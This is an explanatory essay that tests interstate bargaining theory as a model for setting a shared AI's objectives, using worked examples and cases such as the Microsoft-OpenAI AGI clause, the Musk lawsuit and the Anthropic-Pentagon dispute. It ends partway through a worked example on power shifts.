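# Where Bargains Between States Fail as Models for Deciding a Shared AI's Objectives

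## How bargains between states work, and why they are proposed as a model for AI

A shared AI is one AI system, or one family of systems, that acts for several parties at once. These parties are called its principals, and each has a say in its objectives. Its objectives are what its builders make it pursue, including the limits it must respect along the way. A couple who share a household robot are its principals. If two governments pooled their best researchers and ran one system for science, industry and defence, they would be its principals, and its objectives would matter to everybody else. The governments would have to agree in advance on what the system should do when their wishes conflict.

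People who propose a shared AI for rival powers usually draw on how states already bargain with each other. States sign treaties, trade concessions and set up international bodies in which the powerful have more votes or a veto. These methods are attractive because some bargains over arms, money and territory have lasted for decades, even though states have no government above them and have often been enemies. Whether the same methods could settle what a powerful AI should pursue depends on how they work.

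### Who proposes a shared AI

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, the computer scientist Andrew Critch (2017) considered two parties who might build or buy one machine to act for both of them. If they cannot agree on what it should do, each can get its own instead. A couple would then have two robots that quarrel, and two nations could end up in an arms race that leaves each less time to make sure its system is safe. Critch concluded that whose values a joint system ought to serve matters only if the terms attract both parties, and that a difficult negotiation makes them more likely to walk away.

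In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025), a philosopher and a law professor, propose a joint lab to avoid the dangers of a race between the two leading AI powers. The country that comes second may face a rival with unassailable military power, and a country that sees itself falling behind has reason to attack while it still can. If both obtained equally powerful AI at the same time, the present balance between them would hold. A promise to share models would be easy to carry out, since a model is computer code and copying it costs almost nothing, but either country could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one.

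Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading lab from each country and making the merged lab the best in the world. They suggest calling it OpenSeek, after OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would channel their AI investment into it. The lab would train one base model and fine-tune two versions, one for American politics and values and one for Chinese. The two countries would also split inference compute (the computing power that runs finished models) roughly equally, because an excellent model is little use to a state that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

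Having two versions would spare the partners a lot of argument over objectives, though they would still share the base model and its safety limits. The plan does less about secrecy, since each government would still have to trust that the other was not keeping its best people and ideas for a hidden national project.

*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article from the Center on Long-Term Risk, distinguishes two ways developers might keep their AI systems from clashing. They can build separate systems with compatible features, or they can build a single joint system. OpenSeek falls between the two. A joint system removes the need for bargaining between machines, but the developers must then bargain over which trade-offs between their own goals it should make. The article considers a joint system better for the world, but suggests that developers probably have at least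 weak reasons to prefer separate ones.

The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested an international AI project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues for a verified US-China deal to slow development and spread AI broadly. The two governments have taken a small step in this direction. In May 2026 their leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

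There is also strong pressure to race rather than bargain. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level general AI first. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe an American debate in which many people take a race for granted, but they themselves doubt that China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence.

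Rivals have built expensive things together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites US-Russian work in space and the ITER fusion project, whose members share costs that would strain any one of them. But a fusion reactor makes no choices on its members' behalf, so they had to agree on who pays and who learns what, but not on whose interests come first.

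### Dividing what there is to gain

Every negotiation has a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no deal. The bargaining surplus is what the parties gain together by agreeing instead, and they have a reason to negotiate only if there is one. Usually both parties would accept many of the deals that share this surplus, but they disagree about which is best.

Suppose two parties value a deal at u₁ and u₂, and having no deal at d₁ and d₂. The mathematician John Nash showed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) that rational parties should choose the deal that makes the product (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) as large as possible.

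Nash derived the product from four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. The parties should not settle on one deal when another would suit both of them better. If they would choose a deal from a list, they should still choose it after other deals are removed from the list. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. The scale on which either party measures its own satisfaction should not affect the outcome. Only the deal with the largest product meets all four conditions. Nash assumed idealised bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes.

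Suppose states A and B can divide 100 units of effort from a joint AI, and each unit is worth the same to either state. If the talks fail, each builds its own weaker system, worth 20 units to it. The surplus from agreeing is 100 − 20 − 20 = 60. If A receives x units, the product of the two states' gains is (x − 20)(80 − x), which is largest at x = 50. Each state then gets the 20 units it could have had alone plus half of the surplus.

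Suppose A's national programme improves, so that going it alone would be worth 40. The product becomes (x − 40)(80 − x), which is largest at x = 60. A's share has risen by 10 units and B's has fallen by 10, although the joint system is no better than before and A has put nothing more into it. In general, A's share is 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2, where d₁ and d₂ are the values of A's and B's fallbacks, so A's share rises by one unit for every two units its fallback improves.

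| Situation | A's fallback | B's fallback | Surplus | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| A improves its own system | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| A becomes able to wreck B's system | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Both see more danger in a race | 10 | 10 | 80 | 50 | 50 |

A gains as much by threatening B's fallback as by improving its own, which is one reason rivals run arms programmes while they negotiate. Rendall and colleagues stress that humanity could lose control of AI altogether in a race, and a state that comes to believe this must value racing less, even if it expects to win. If this shared danger lowers the value of racing equally for both states, they have more to gain from a deal and no new reason to quarrel over their shares.

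Identical units keep the arithmetic simple, but they leave out the differences in what parties value, which produce much of the surplus in a bargain. In Nash's example, two men barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, because each gives up things that the other values more. Two principals of an AI could gain in the same way if one cared mostly about medicine and the other about energy.

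In formal work on AI, the principals usually bargain over the weights in a sum instead of dividing up units. The machine maximises w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome serves each principal and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Critch proved that when the principals hold different beliefs about the world, fixed weights miss gains that one could have without loss to the other. To capture those gains, the machine has to shift priority over time towards the principal whose beliefs better predicted what it observed. Both can welcome this term beforehand because each expects their own beliefs to predict better, just as two people with opposite opinions of a horse can both welcome a bet on it.

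### Why some deal beats war

In the simple case that Nash treated, neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, but states can do so by force. The political scientist James Fearon therefore took war as the fallback when bargaining fails, and in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) he asked why rational leaders ever go to war. War destroys lives and resources, so both sides would have done better to agree at the start on whatever division of territory or influence it ends in.

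States A and B are in dispute over something worth 1 in total. If they fought, A would win with probability p, the winner would take everything, and the war would cost A c₁ and B c₂. Fighting is therefore worth p − c₁ to A and 1 − p − c₂ to B. A prefers any peaceful share larger than p − c₁, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than p + c₂, so any share for A between those two figures is better for both than war. This bargaining range is c₁ + c₂ wide, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. In Fearon's example, two players can either agree on how to divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off.

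With these war values as the disagreement point, Nash's solution gives A a share of p + (c₂ − c₁)/2, which is A's chance of winning, adjusted in favour of the side that would suffer less. This is why bargains between states reflect their relative power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, gives the example of a strong state with an 80 percent chance of beating a weak one. Both states do better by dividing the stakes roughly 80 to 20 than by fighting.

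The result depends on three assumptions. There is a true probability that each side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the stakes. Fearon thought none of these assumptions was demanding. Several familiar explanations of war therefore explain very little. No government stands over states to prevent war, and leaders may well expect to gain more from fighting than they lose, but neither fact explains why they failed to find the deal that both sides would have preferred.

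Fearon found two explanations that do. One is private information. Leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that the other side does not, and they have reason to exaggerate to get better terms. If both players in the $100 example feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split can satisfy them both. They cannot resolve this by talking, because a weak state would make the same boasts as a strong one. The problem is greater with AI. Planes and missiles are easy to count, as Rendall and colleagues observe, whereas assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

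The other explanation is the commitment problem, a party's inability to make a believable promise because it will later have reason to break it. A rising state may offer generous terms today, but its rival knows that it can demand new ones once it is strong. Fearon traced preventive war to this problem. The growth in power would do no harm by itself if the rising state could commit to keeping its terms. Formal models also address how fast power must shift before bargaining fails.

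In the extreme case, one state gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to exploit such a lead. According to the paper, if adversaries are confident that the United States will gain this lead and would use it against them, a credible promise is hard to make, though perhaps feasible with great policy effort and technical breakthroughs. If they remain uncertain, which the paper describes as more realistic, partial reassurance may be enough to keep them from attacking first.

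Fearon also considered stakes that nobody can divide, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He accepted that such stakes could lead to war but doubted that they explain many wars. States can add money or concessions on other matters to a deal, and in principle they can take turns or draw lots. When they do none of these things, the obstacle is usually domestic politics.

### Keeping a deal with no court above it

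States can still be tempted to cheat on a deal that they all prefer to war. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) separated the problem of bargaining over which of many possible agreements to adopt from the later problem of enforcing the one chosen. States have no court above them, so they need a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps because breaking it would leave it worse off. Repeated interaction makes such agreements possible. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union could leave each other's spy satellites alone because each understood that if it shot one down, it would lose its own.

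How well the threat works depends on how much a state values future payoffs. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one year later counts today. Suppose a state earns 3 a year while both sides keep a deal, 5 in a year when it cheats, and 1 a year once the other side has stopped cooperating for good. Cheating gains it 2 now and loses it 2 in every later year, so it keeps the deal if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. How quickly the other side notices cheating matters just as much. If that takes two years, the state earns 5 twice, and it keeps the deal only if δ is at least about 0.71. Much of the work of arms inspectors and international secretariats is to shorten that delay.

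In Fearon's 1998 model, the longer states expect an agreement to last, the easier it is to enforce, but the more reason they have to hold out for better terms before signing. If an AI's objectives would shape many decades, the model implies that negotiating them should be very hard.

Some writers think a joint AI would need little enforcement. The article from the Center on Long-Term Risk compares developers to two friends who want to go to a concert together but disagree about whether to hear Bach or Stravinsky. They may fail to agree, but once they have chosen, neither gains by going off alone. The comparison holds only if neither partner would gain from a second, private AI. Goldstein and Salib's fear of secret models suggests that states would gain a lot from one. If so, the partners would have to monitor each other, as states do under arms control agreements.

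International bodies give more powerful states more formal say, so that members need not test their strength on every decision. In the International Monetary Fund, a country's votes depend mostly on its quota, which reflects the size of its economy. Amendments to the Fund's articles need 85 percent of the votes, and since the United States holds more than 15 percent, it can block them by itself. On the UN Security Council, a substantive resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members. But a strong state accepts an unwelcome decision only while it prefers membership to the alternative, so the disagreement point still limits what a vote can impose on it.

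### What the model assumes

The theory and the institutions rest on conditions that people who study states can usually take for granted.

- The parties are lasting states. Retaliation ten years from now deters cheating today only if both parties will still be there and can answer for what their own people do.
- Power moves slowly. A power shift is a change over time in what each party could secure by force or by acting alone, and a large one can leave yesterday's terms outside the range that both sides prefer to a fight.
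- No outside enforcer exists, so the parties' own threats have to hold the deal together. Rendall and colleagues mention two ways in which AI might change this: it might let countries make binding commitments, or it might give one state so decisive a lead that hierarchy replaces anarchy.
- The parties can reopen the terms. A state that dislikes a treaty can seek amendments or withdraw, which makes a mistake in the first draft bearable.
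- The stakes are divisible, or the parties can make up the difference with money and concessions elsewhere.
- The parties' wants stay fixed. Nash and Fearon both take what each side values as given, and the deal itself does nothing to alter it.

These conditions can be used to test any historical analogy, because a precedent applies to a new case only if the features that made it work are present there too. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, reason similarly about policy in general. They ask what special circumstances superintelligence would bring and how those should move people of any outlook from the policies they favour in ordinary times, rather than defending one political ideal.

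Goldstein and Salib apply much the same test to nuclear arms control. In the New START treaty, the United States and Russia agreed to halve their strategic missile launchers. Such disarmament is worthwhile because a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or health care. Frontier AI offers no such saving, since the models that would serve armies are the same ones that would cure diseases and create wealth, and they conclude that AI disarmament is a "nonstarter". That conclusion is too strong for anyone who shares Kokotajlo's view of the dangers, because a party that thinks a race is likely to end in disaster may accept a delay in the benefits. But Goldstein and Salib are right that AI disarmament lacks this saving, and they also point out that a leader in AI, unlike a leader in missiles, can bring its rival level at once by handing over a copy.

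## When the parties are companies and individuals as well as governments

Companies build the leading AI systems. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, knew of no frontier project run by a national government or an international body. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.) Executives and staff at a handful of firms therefore decide what these systems pursue, and they answer to investors, customers and the governments whose laws they live under. Governments bargaining over a shared AI would have to include these companies or force them to comply.

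### What a state has that a company or a person lacks

Unlike companies and individuals, a state governs a territory, outlasts its leaders, claims to speak for a population, and has no court above it that can compel it.

| | State | Company | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Governs its own | Owns or rents sites under some state's law | Lives under some state's law |
| Continuity | Outlasts its leaders | May last for centuries, but its owners can sell, merge or dissolve it | Dies, and may have a change of mind before that |
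| Speaks for | A population, with more or less justification | Its shareholders, or a mission in its charter | One person |
| Courts | Answers only to those it accepts | Can sue and be sued | Can sue and be sued, but may lack the money |
| Can withhold | Land, energy, market access, force | Models, expertise, computing power | Usually one subscription or one job's labour |

Each data centre that runs an AI model stands in some country and draws on its power grid. Bostrom suggests that an AI company could spread its data centres over several countries. If the company's home government then broke its promises to foreign investors, other governments could seize the data centres on their own soil. This would give the investors some security, but the company would still have no territory of its own to retreat to.

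OpenAI shows how much a company can change while keeping its name. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter, and Microsoft held about 27 percent after the change. In 2026 it filed for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Anyone who had made a deal with OpenAI in its first year would now face different owners with different legal rights. States change too, but a treaty normally binds later governments. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia took over the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council and the main Soviet obligations under nuclear arms treaties.

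Individuals are in an even weaker position, because most of them have no threat to make. Nash's solution does not capture this weakness, because it assumes that every party must agree. In the earlier example, two states with fallbacks of 20 shared 100 units. If a third party with a fallback of zero also had to consent, the surplus would still be 60, and splitting it equally would give each state 40 and the third party 20. But the states can go ahead without any particular citizen, so they have no reason to offer that citizen 20 units or even a place in the negotiations. The citizen's share then depends on whether one of the negotiators cares about them or needs their vote.

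A few individuals do have something to withhold, such as a fortune or rare technical skill, and ordinary employees can withhold their labor as a group. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, pressure from employees and investors brought him back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its staff.

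### Why a company's fallback depends on the law

A company's disagreement point depends on what its government lets it do, whereas a state's depends mainly on what it can do for itself. Bostrom lists the tools that the US government already uses on defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin. The government is their main customer, controls what they may share with foreigners, and places its own staff in their plants. Under the Defense Production Act, it can make them disclose their capabilities and put its orders first. It can also stop foreign investors from buying control of them.

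He thinks AI companies may be easier to take over than arms makers. Arms makers protect themselves partly by spreading factories and jobs across politically important districts. An AI company might employ few people, earn enormous profits and be blamed for job losses elsewhere.

A company's legal position also matters to the foreign government negotiating with the company's home state. Suppose states A and B need a model that belongs to a company in A. Each state still has a fallback of 20, there are 100 units to share, and all parties whose consent is needed split the surplus equally.

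| The company's position under A's law | Company's fallback | A's government gets | B's government gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It may refuse and go on selling its model | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| It may refuse, but A would then ban its model | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| A may seize the model and run it without the company | No consent needed | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In this example B loses as much as A does when the company has a good fallback, so B has a reason to care about A's domestic law. The last row probably overstates what B gets, because a government that could seize the model would also have a better fallback than 20 and would use it to demand more than half.

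### Bargaining at home and abroad at once

Governments have always had to negotiate with their own side as well as with each other. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). At Level I, the governments' negotiators seek a provisional agreement. At Level II, each negotiator needs approval for it from the people at home whose support it depends on, such as a legislature, ministry, industry or trade union. Putnam called the set of agreements that would pass at home a side's win-set. The governments can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap.

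Large win-sets make a deal more likely, but a state with a small one can get better terms. If states A and B have equal fallbacks but A's legislature will ratify nothing below 55 of the 100 units, the best available deal by Nash's measure gives A 55 units instead of 50. If B's legislature also refuses anything below 50, no division satisfies both legislatures and the talks fail, although both countries would have gained from an even split.

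Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it wants to keep the promise but cannot win the support it needs at home. President Woodrow Wilson, for example, negotiated the Treaty of Versailles, but the US Senate rejected it. Divisions at home can also make a deal possible. Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. A faction in each country already favoured the promised policy for domestic reasons, and pressure from abroad helped it win.

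The people at Level II mostly approve or obstruct a deal, and once they approve it, the government usually carries out much of it with its own officials and forces. But a company that holds the technology has to carry out the deal itself, perhaps for years, and it can do so slowly or badly. It also knows more than its own government about what its models can do, so the private information that Fearon identified as a cause of war between states can also cause conflict between a negotiator and its own side. The company can also deal directly with foreign governments as a customer, supplier or signatory.

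OpenSeek, the merged lab that Goldstein and Salib propose for the United States and China, would face all of these problems. The two governments would sign the agreement, but most of the researchers and models would come from companies. Each government would have to persuade or compel a company to give up its most valuable property, and judge whether the other could do the same. Even a sincere promise would give the other government little assurance if the government making it could not control its companies.

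### A contract that turned on AGI

For several years Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause back to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. The clause let OpenAI take a large investment from Microsoft without promising it rights to the most powerful systems OpenAI might build.

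It was hard to say when AGI had arrived. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves a lot of room for dispute. By 2023, according to a press report that Willison quotes, the two companies had agreed to define it financially, as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. A system could easily meet one definition but not the other. For example, it might do most human work and still earn modest profits because competitors sold something similar cheaply.

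In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with others.

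A further amendment in April 2026 removed most of what had depended on the declaration, which the partners might have fought over, and relied instead on dates and a payment cap. OpenAI's payments are now capped and run until 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", in the words of Microsoft (2026). Microsoft's licence still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) conclude that the clause is gone.

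Two rival states would have found this harder. Microsoft owned 27 percent of OpenAI, so it would have borne more than a quarter of any loss in value it inflicted on its partner. States hold no such stakes in each other, and one may gain from damaging the other's fallback. Microsoft could also have gone to court. When Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a cloud computing deal, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement, according to Directions on Microsoft, but it took no legal action.

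The contract has a serious gap as a precedent for a bargain over objectives. Its published terms cover licences, revenue and computing power, and require "appropriate safety guardrails" on models built after AGI, but they don't specify what those models should pursue or who should decide.

### A founding bargain that ended in court

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI concerned the organization's purpose. Musk, a co-founder who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying a shared vision of a nonprofit that would guide AI for the good of humanity. Altman and OpenAI replied that they had never promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and argued that Musk had sued because he could not have sole control. The founders had argued about control from the start. Altman testified that they set up OpenAI partly because they thought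 no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are".

After a three-week trial in California, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims on May 18, 2026, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jurors answered questions only about the time limit, not the allegations, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk's lawyer stressed to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, that there was no finding on whether anyone had breached a charitable trust. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The trial judge suggested he might struggle there because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact, Fortune (2026) reported.

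The court therefore ended the case without deciding what the founders had promised each other. States usually write such promises down in detail, partly because they expect to quarrel over them later. A few people who trust each other may not, and their understanding can end when one of them leaves. Musk also had a fallback that hardly anyone else could match. He stopped funding OpenAI and in 2023 founded a competitor, xAI.

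The intended beneficiaries of OpenAI's mission, all of humanity, were not parties to the case. American law generally makes state attorneys general responsible for protecting the public's interest in a charity. This gives the public some protection, but it depends on the officials of one or two American states.

### A company that refused its government's terms

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department is the closest of the live disputes to a bargain over an AI's objectives, because it concerned the limits on what a model may do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion, describes the events. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the department's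 head, Pete Hegseth, told his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing national security work. In a separate case over a parallel designation, a judge in California had ruled for Anthropic, finding that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. Anthropic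 said after the September ruling that it was considering further review, but the exclusion stands and the department says it has stopped using Claude.

The majority's argument is about a commitment problem. A company that can retrain a model at any time cannot easily convince a customer that it will leave the model alone. The problem is smaller with ordinary weapons, because a manufacturer usually cannot alter a missile after delivery. With a shared AI, every principal that did not control the training would face this problem. If one company trained a system for several governments, each would need some assurance that neither the company nor its home government would change the system later.

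The dispute can also be read as a small case of bargaining from fallbacks. Anthropic had many other customers and the department had other suppliers, so each preferred its fallback to the other's terms, and they reached no deal. The department did not seize the model or force Anthropic to retrain it. If it had, Anthropic's fallback would have been much worse and its two prohibitions harder to defend.

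### Who writes the objectives now

The developer decides a shared AI's objectives unless a deal with a customer or government requires otherwise. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under this value, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of it, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

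Users of a shared AI such as OpenAI's have some say over what it does for them, but OpenAI decides how much, and it can revise the whole arrangement without asking them. In October, for example, OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. Governments would expect to ratify such a change to a treaty, whereas a user who dislikes it can complain or switch to a competitor that also writes its own rules.

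Companies have begun to sign international commitments alongside governments. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

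The three companies named here are all American, and they made promises to foreign governments that their own government had not made. In Putnam's scheme, a government negotiates abroad and then seeks approval at home, but these companies dealt with foreign governments without their own. They can keep their promises only as long as American law lets them, and a country that relies on their alerts has no promise from Washington that it won't classify those alerts.

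The next bargain might be among companies alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up. The companies would at least be promising something they control. But competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, so they might still need a government's permission. A lab that stayed out would also gain from the others' restraint.

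### Precedents for a mixed table

Defenders of the international model can reply that bargains between states have long included private parties. COMSAT, a private company, represented the United States in the Intelsat consortium. The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, goes further and gives private parties their own votes. Each member country sends four delegates to its annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The government must choose the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations. Delegates vote individually, and those for employers and workers often vote against their own government.

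A labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes to pass. If every country sends a full delegation and everyone votes, governments cast half the votes, so they also need the support of a third of the private delegates. Employers cast a quarter, too few to block a convention alone. Employers and workers could block one by voting together, and so could the governments. The rule makes each group seek support from the others.

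The ILO also addresses the weakness of individuals by representing workers through trade unions. A single worker can threaten little and will eventually retire, but a union lasts, speaks for many people and can call a strike. Users of a shared AI, or people whose lives it affects, could in principle form organisations and send delegates too. To have bargaining power, these organisations would need something to withhold. Workers can withhold their labour, but that threat is weaker if the AI under negotiation can do their jobs.

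This precedent is limited after the conference votes, because a convention binds only the states that ratify it, and they apply it through their own laws. Neither Britain nor the United States has ever ratified the first convention, which dates from 1919 and covers the eight-hour day in industry. Such gaps do tolerable harm in labour law, because each country that ratifies still improves conditions for its own workers. But a single AI system's objectives apply to all its principals at once, so no country could ratify its own version unless the builders made separate ones, as OpenSeek would. A labour convention can also survive some cheating because there are many employers, whereas any one of a handful of AI companies could defeat an agreement by walking out.

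Under Bostrom's open global investment model, people and governments buy their say instead. In its fullest form, one company listed on the stock market leads AGI development. People and governments everywhere, including the host country's rivals, may buy its shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent per country. The host government regulates the company but promises not to nationalise it, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom regards this as close to the status quo, and Anthropic has listed on the stock market since he wrote.

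The arrangement is meant to be self-enforcing. If powerful people at home and abroad own shares, they lose money when a government seizes the company, so they have a reason to defend it. Rivals gain a lawful way to profit from the leading project and vote on what it does, so they have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Bostrom admits that this is not enough now to make America's rivals give up their own projects, but he thinks it might persuade them if a race came to look extremely dangerous. Foreign governments could also still influence the company, for example by regulating its products in their own countries and putting diplomatic pressure on the host government.

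He also argues that open investment would be fairer than a national project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. An American national project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans shared it equally, because they are 4.2 percent of the world's population (1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96). Ownership of the world's stocks scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so by this measure a project open to all investors would be somewhat less unequal.

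The comparison works better for money than for control. Bostrom allows for classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and stresses that the numbers are only illustrations. Suppose that out of every 100 shares, 90 carry one vote, 9 carry ten and 1 carries a thousand. Holders of the thousand-vote shares would then have 1 percent of the profits and about 85 percent of the votes. Even with one vote per share, a holder of 20 percent can lose every vote on the AI's objectives to a majority that wants something else. Company law gives minority shareholders some protection against theft by the majority, but very little against a purpose they dislike. They can sell their shares, which is enough for an investor who wanted a return but does not help a government that bought them to influence how the system treats its citizens.

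The host country's law also limits shareholders' influence. In Bostrom's account, the government could forbid the company to release a product or halt development of more advanced models. He expects that AI may move too fast for ordinary regulation, and that the company and government may therefore have to work unusually closely, perhaps with officials inside the company. Foreign shareholders would then have votes in a company whose managers settled its most important decisions in talks with another country's officials.

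### What courts add, and when their help would end

Companies and individuals do have one advantage over states in that they can make enforceable contracts. In the earlier example, a party that cheated received 5 instead of 3 in the first year but only 1 a year after that, so it kept its word if its discount factor was at least 0.5. Now suppose a court can make the cheat pay damages, which average D when cases that win nothing are included. Cheating then brings in 5 − D in the first year, and the threshold falls to (2 − D)/(4 − D). Damages of 1 lower it to one third, and damages of 2 lower it to zero, which means that even a company that cared nothing about the future would gain nothing by cheating.

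Courts can also order people to hand over documents and testify, which makes cheating easier to prove. This gives the reply from mixed bargains some force. A company may be less independent than a state, but its partners can trust its promises more because a court can enforce the contract. Governments could use this by writing the rules for a shared AI into its developer's charter and contracts as well as into a treaty.

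Courts offer the least help where a shared AI would need it most. They are slow. Musk first sued OpenAI in 2024, and the company completed its change of structure before the case came to trial. Courts mostly award money, which can compensate an investor but cannot undo a change in a powerful system's objectives. They tend to defer to governments on national security, and a legislature can change the law they apply. In cross-border disputes, they depend on cooperation between countries. An American and a Chinese company can send a dispute to private arbitrators, and both countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which obliges them to enforce arbitrators' awards. Either country's courts may still refuse if enforcement would violate public policy.

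Above all, a court depends on officials to carry out its orders, and companies obey because the state is stronger than they are. A company whose systems gave it a decisive strategic advantage could ignore a judgment, and so could a government that controlled such a company. Bostrom relies on property law because it is old and widely respected. But he offers his model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and accepts that governance may have to change fundamentally after that.

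## What happens when power shifts faster than the deal can adjust

Fearon traced preventive war to a commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so a rival that expects to be weaker later may prefer to fight now. Partners in a shared AI could face the same choice. If one government expected its partner to stop needing it within a year, it might sabotage the project or start a race while it still had a good chance of winning.

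### Why a rising state cannot promise enough

The political scientist Robert Powell worked out how large a power shift must be before bargaining fails. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) showed that the same problem appears in models of coups, civil wars, party politics and war between states. *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) extended the argument to surprise attacks and disputes over strategic territory.

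Suppose two states share something that produces one unit of benefit a year. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the whole stream is worth B = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Either state can fight for all of it, but fighting destroys a fifth of the value and leaves the winner with 8. If they fought this year, the rising state would win with probability 0.3, so its expected payoff is M₁ = 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 and the declining state's is M₂ = 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. The bargaining surplus is 10 − 2.4 − 5.6 = 2.

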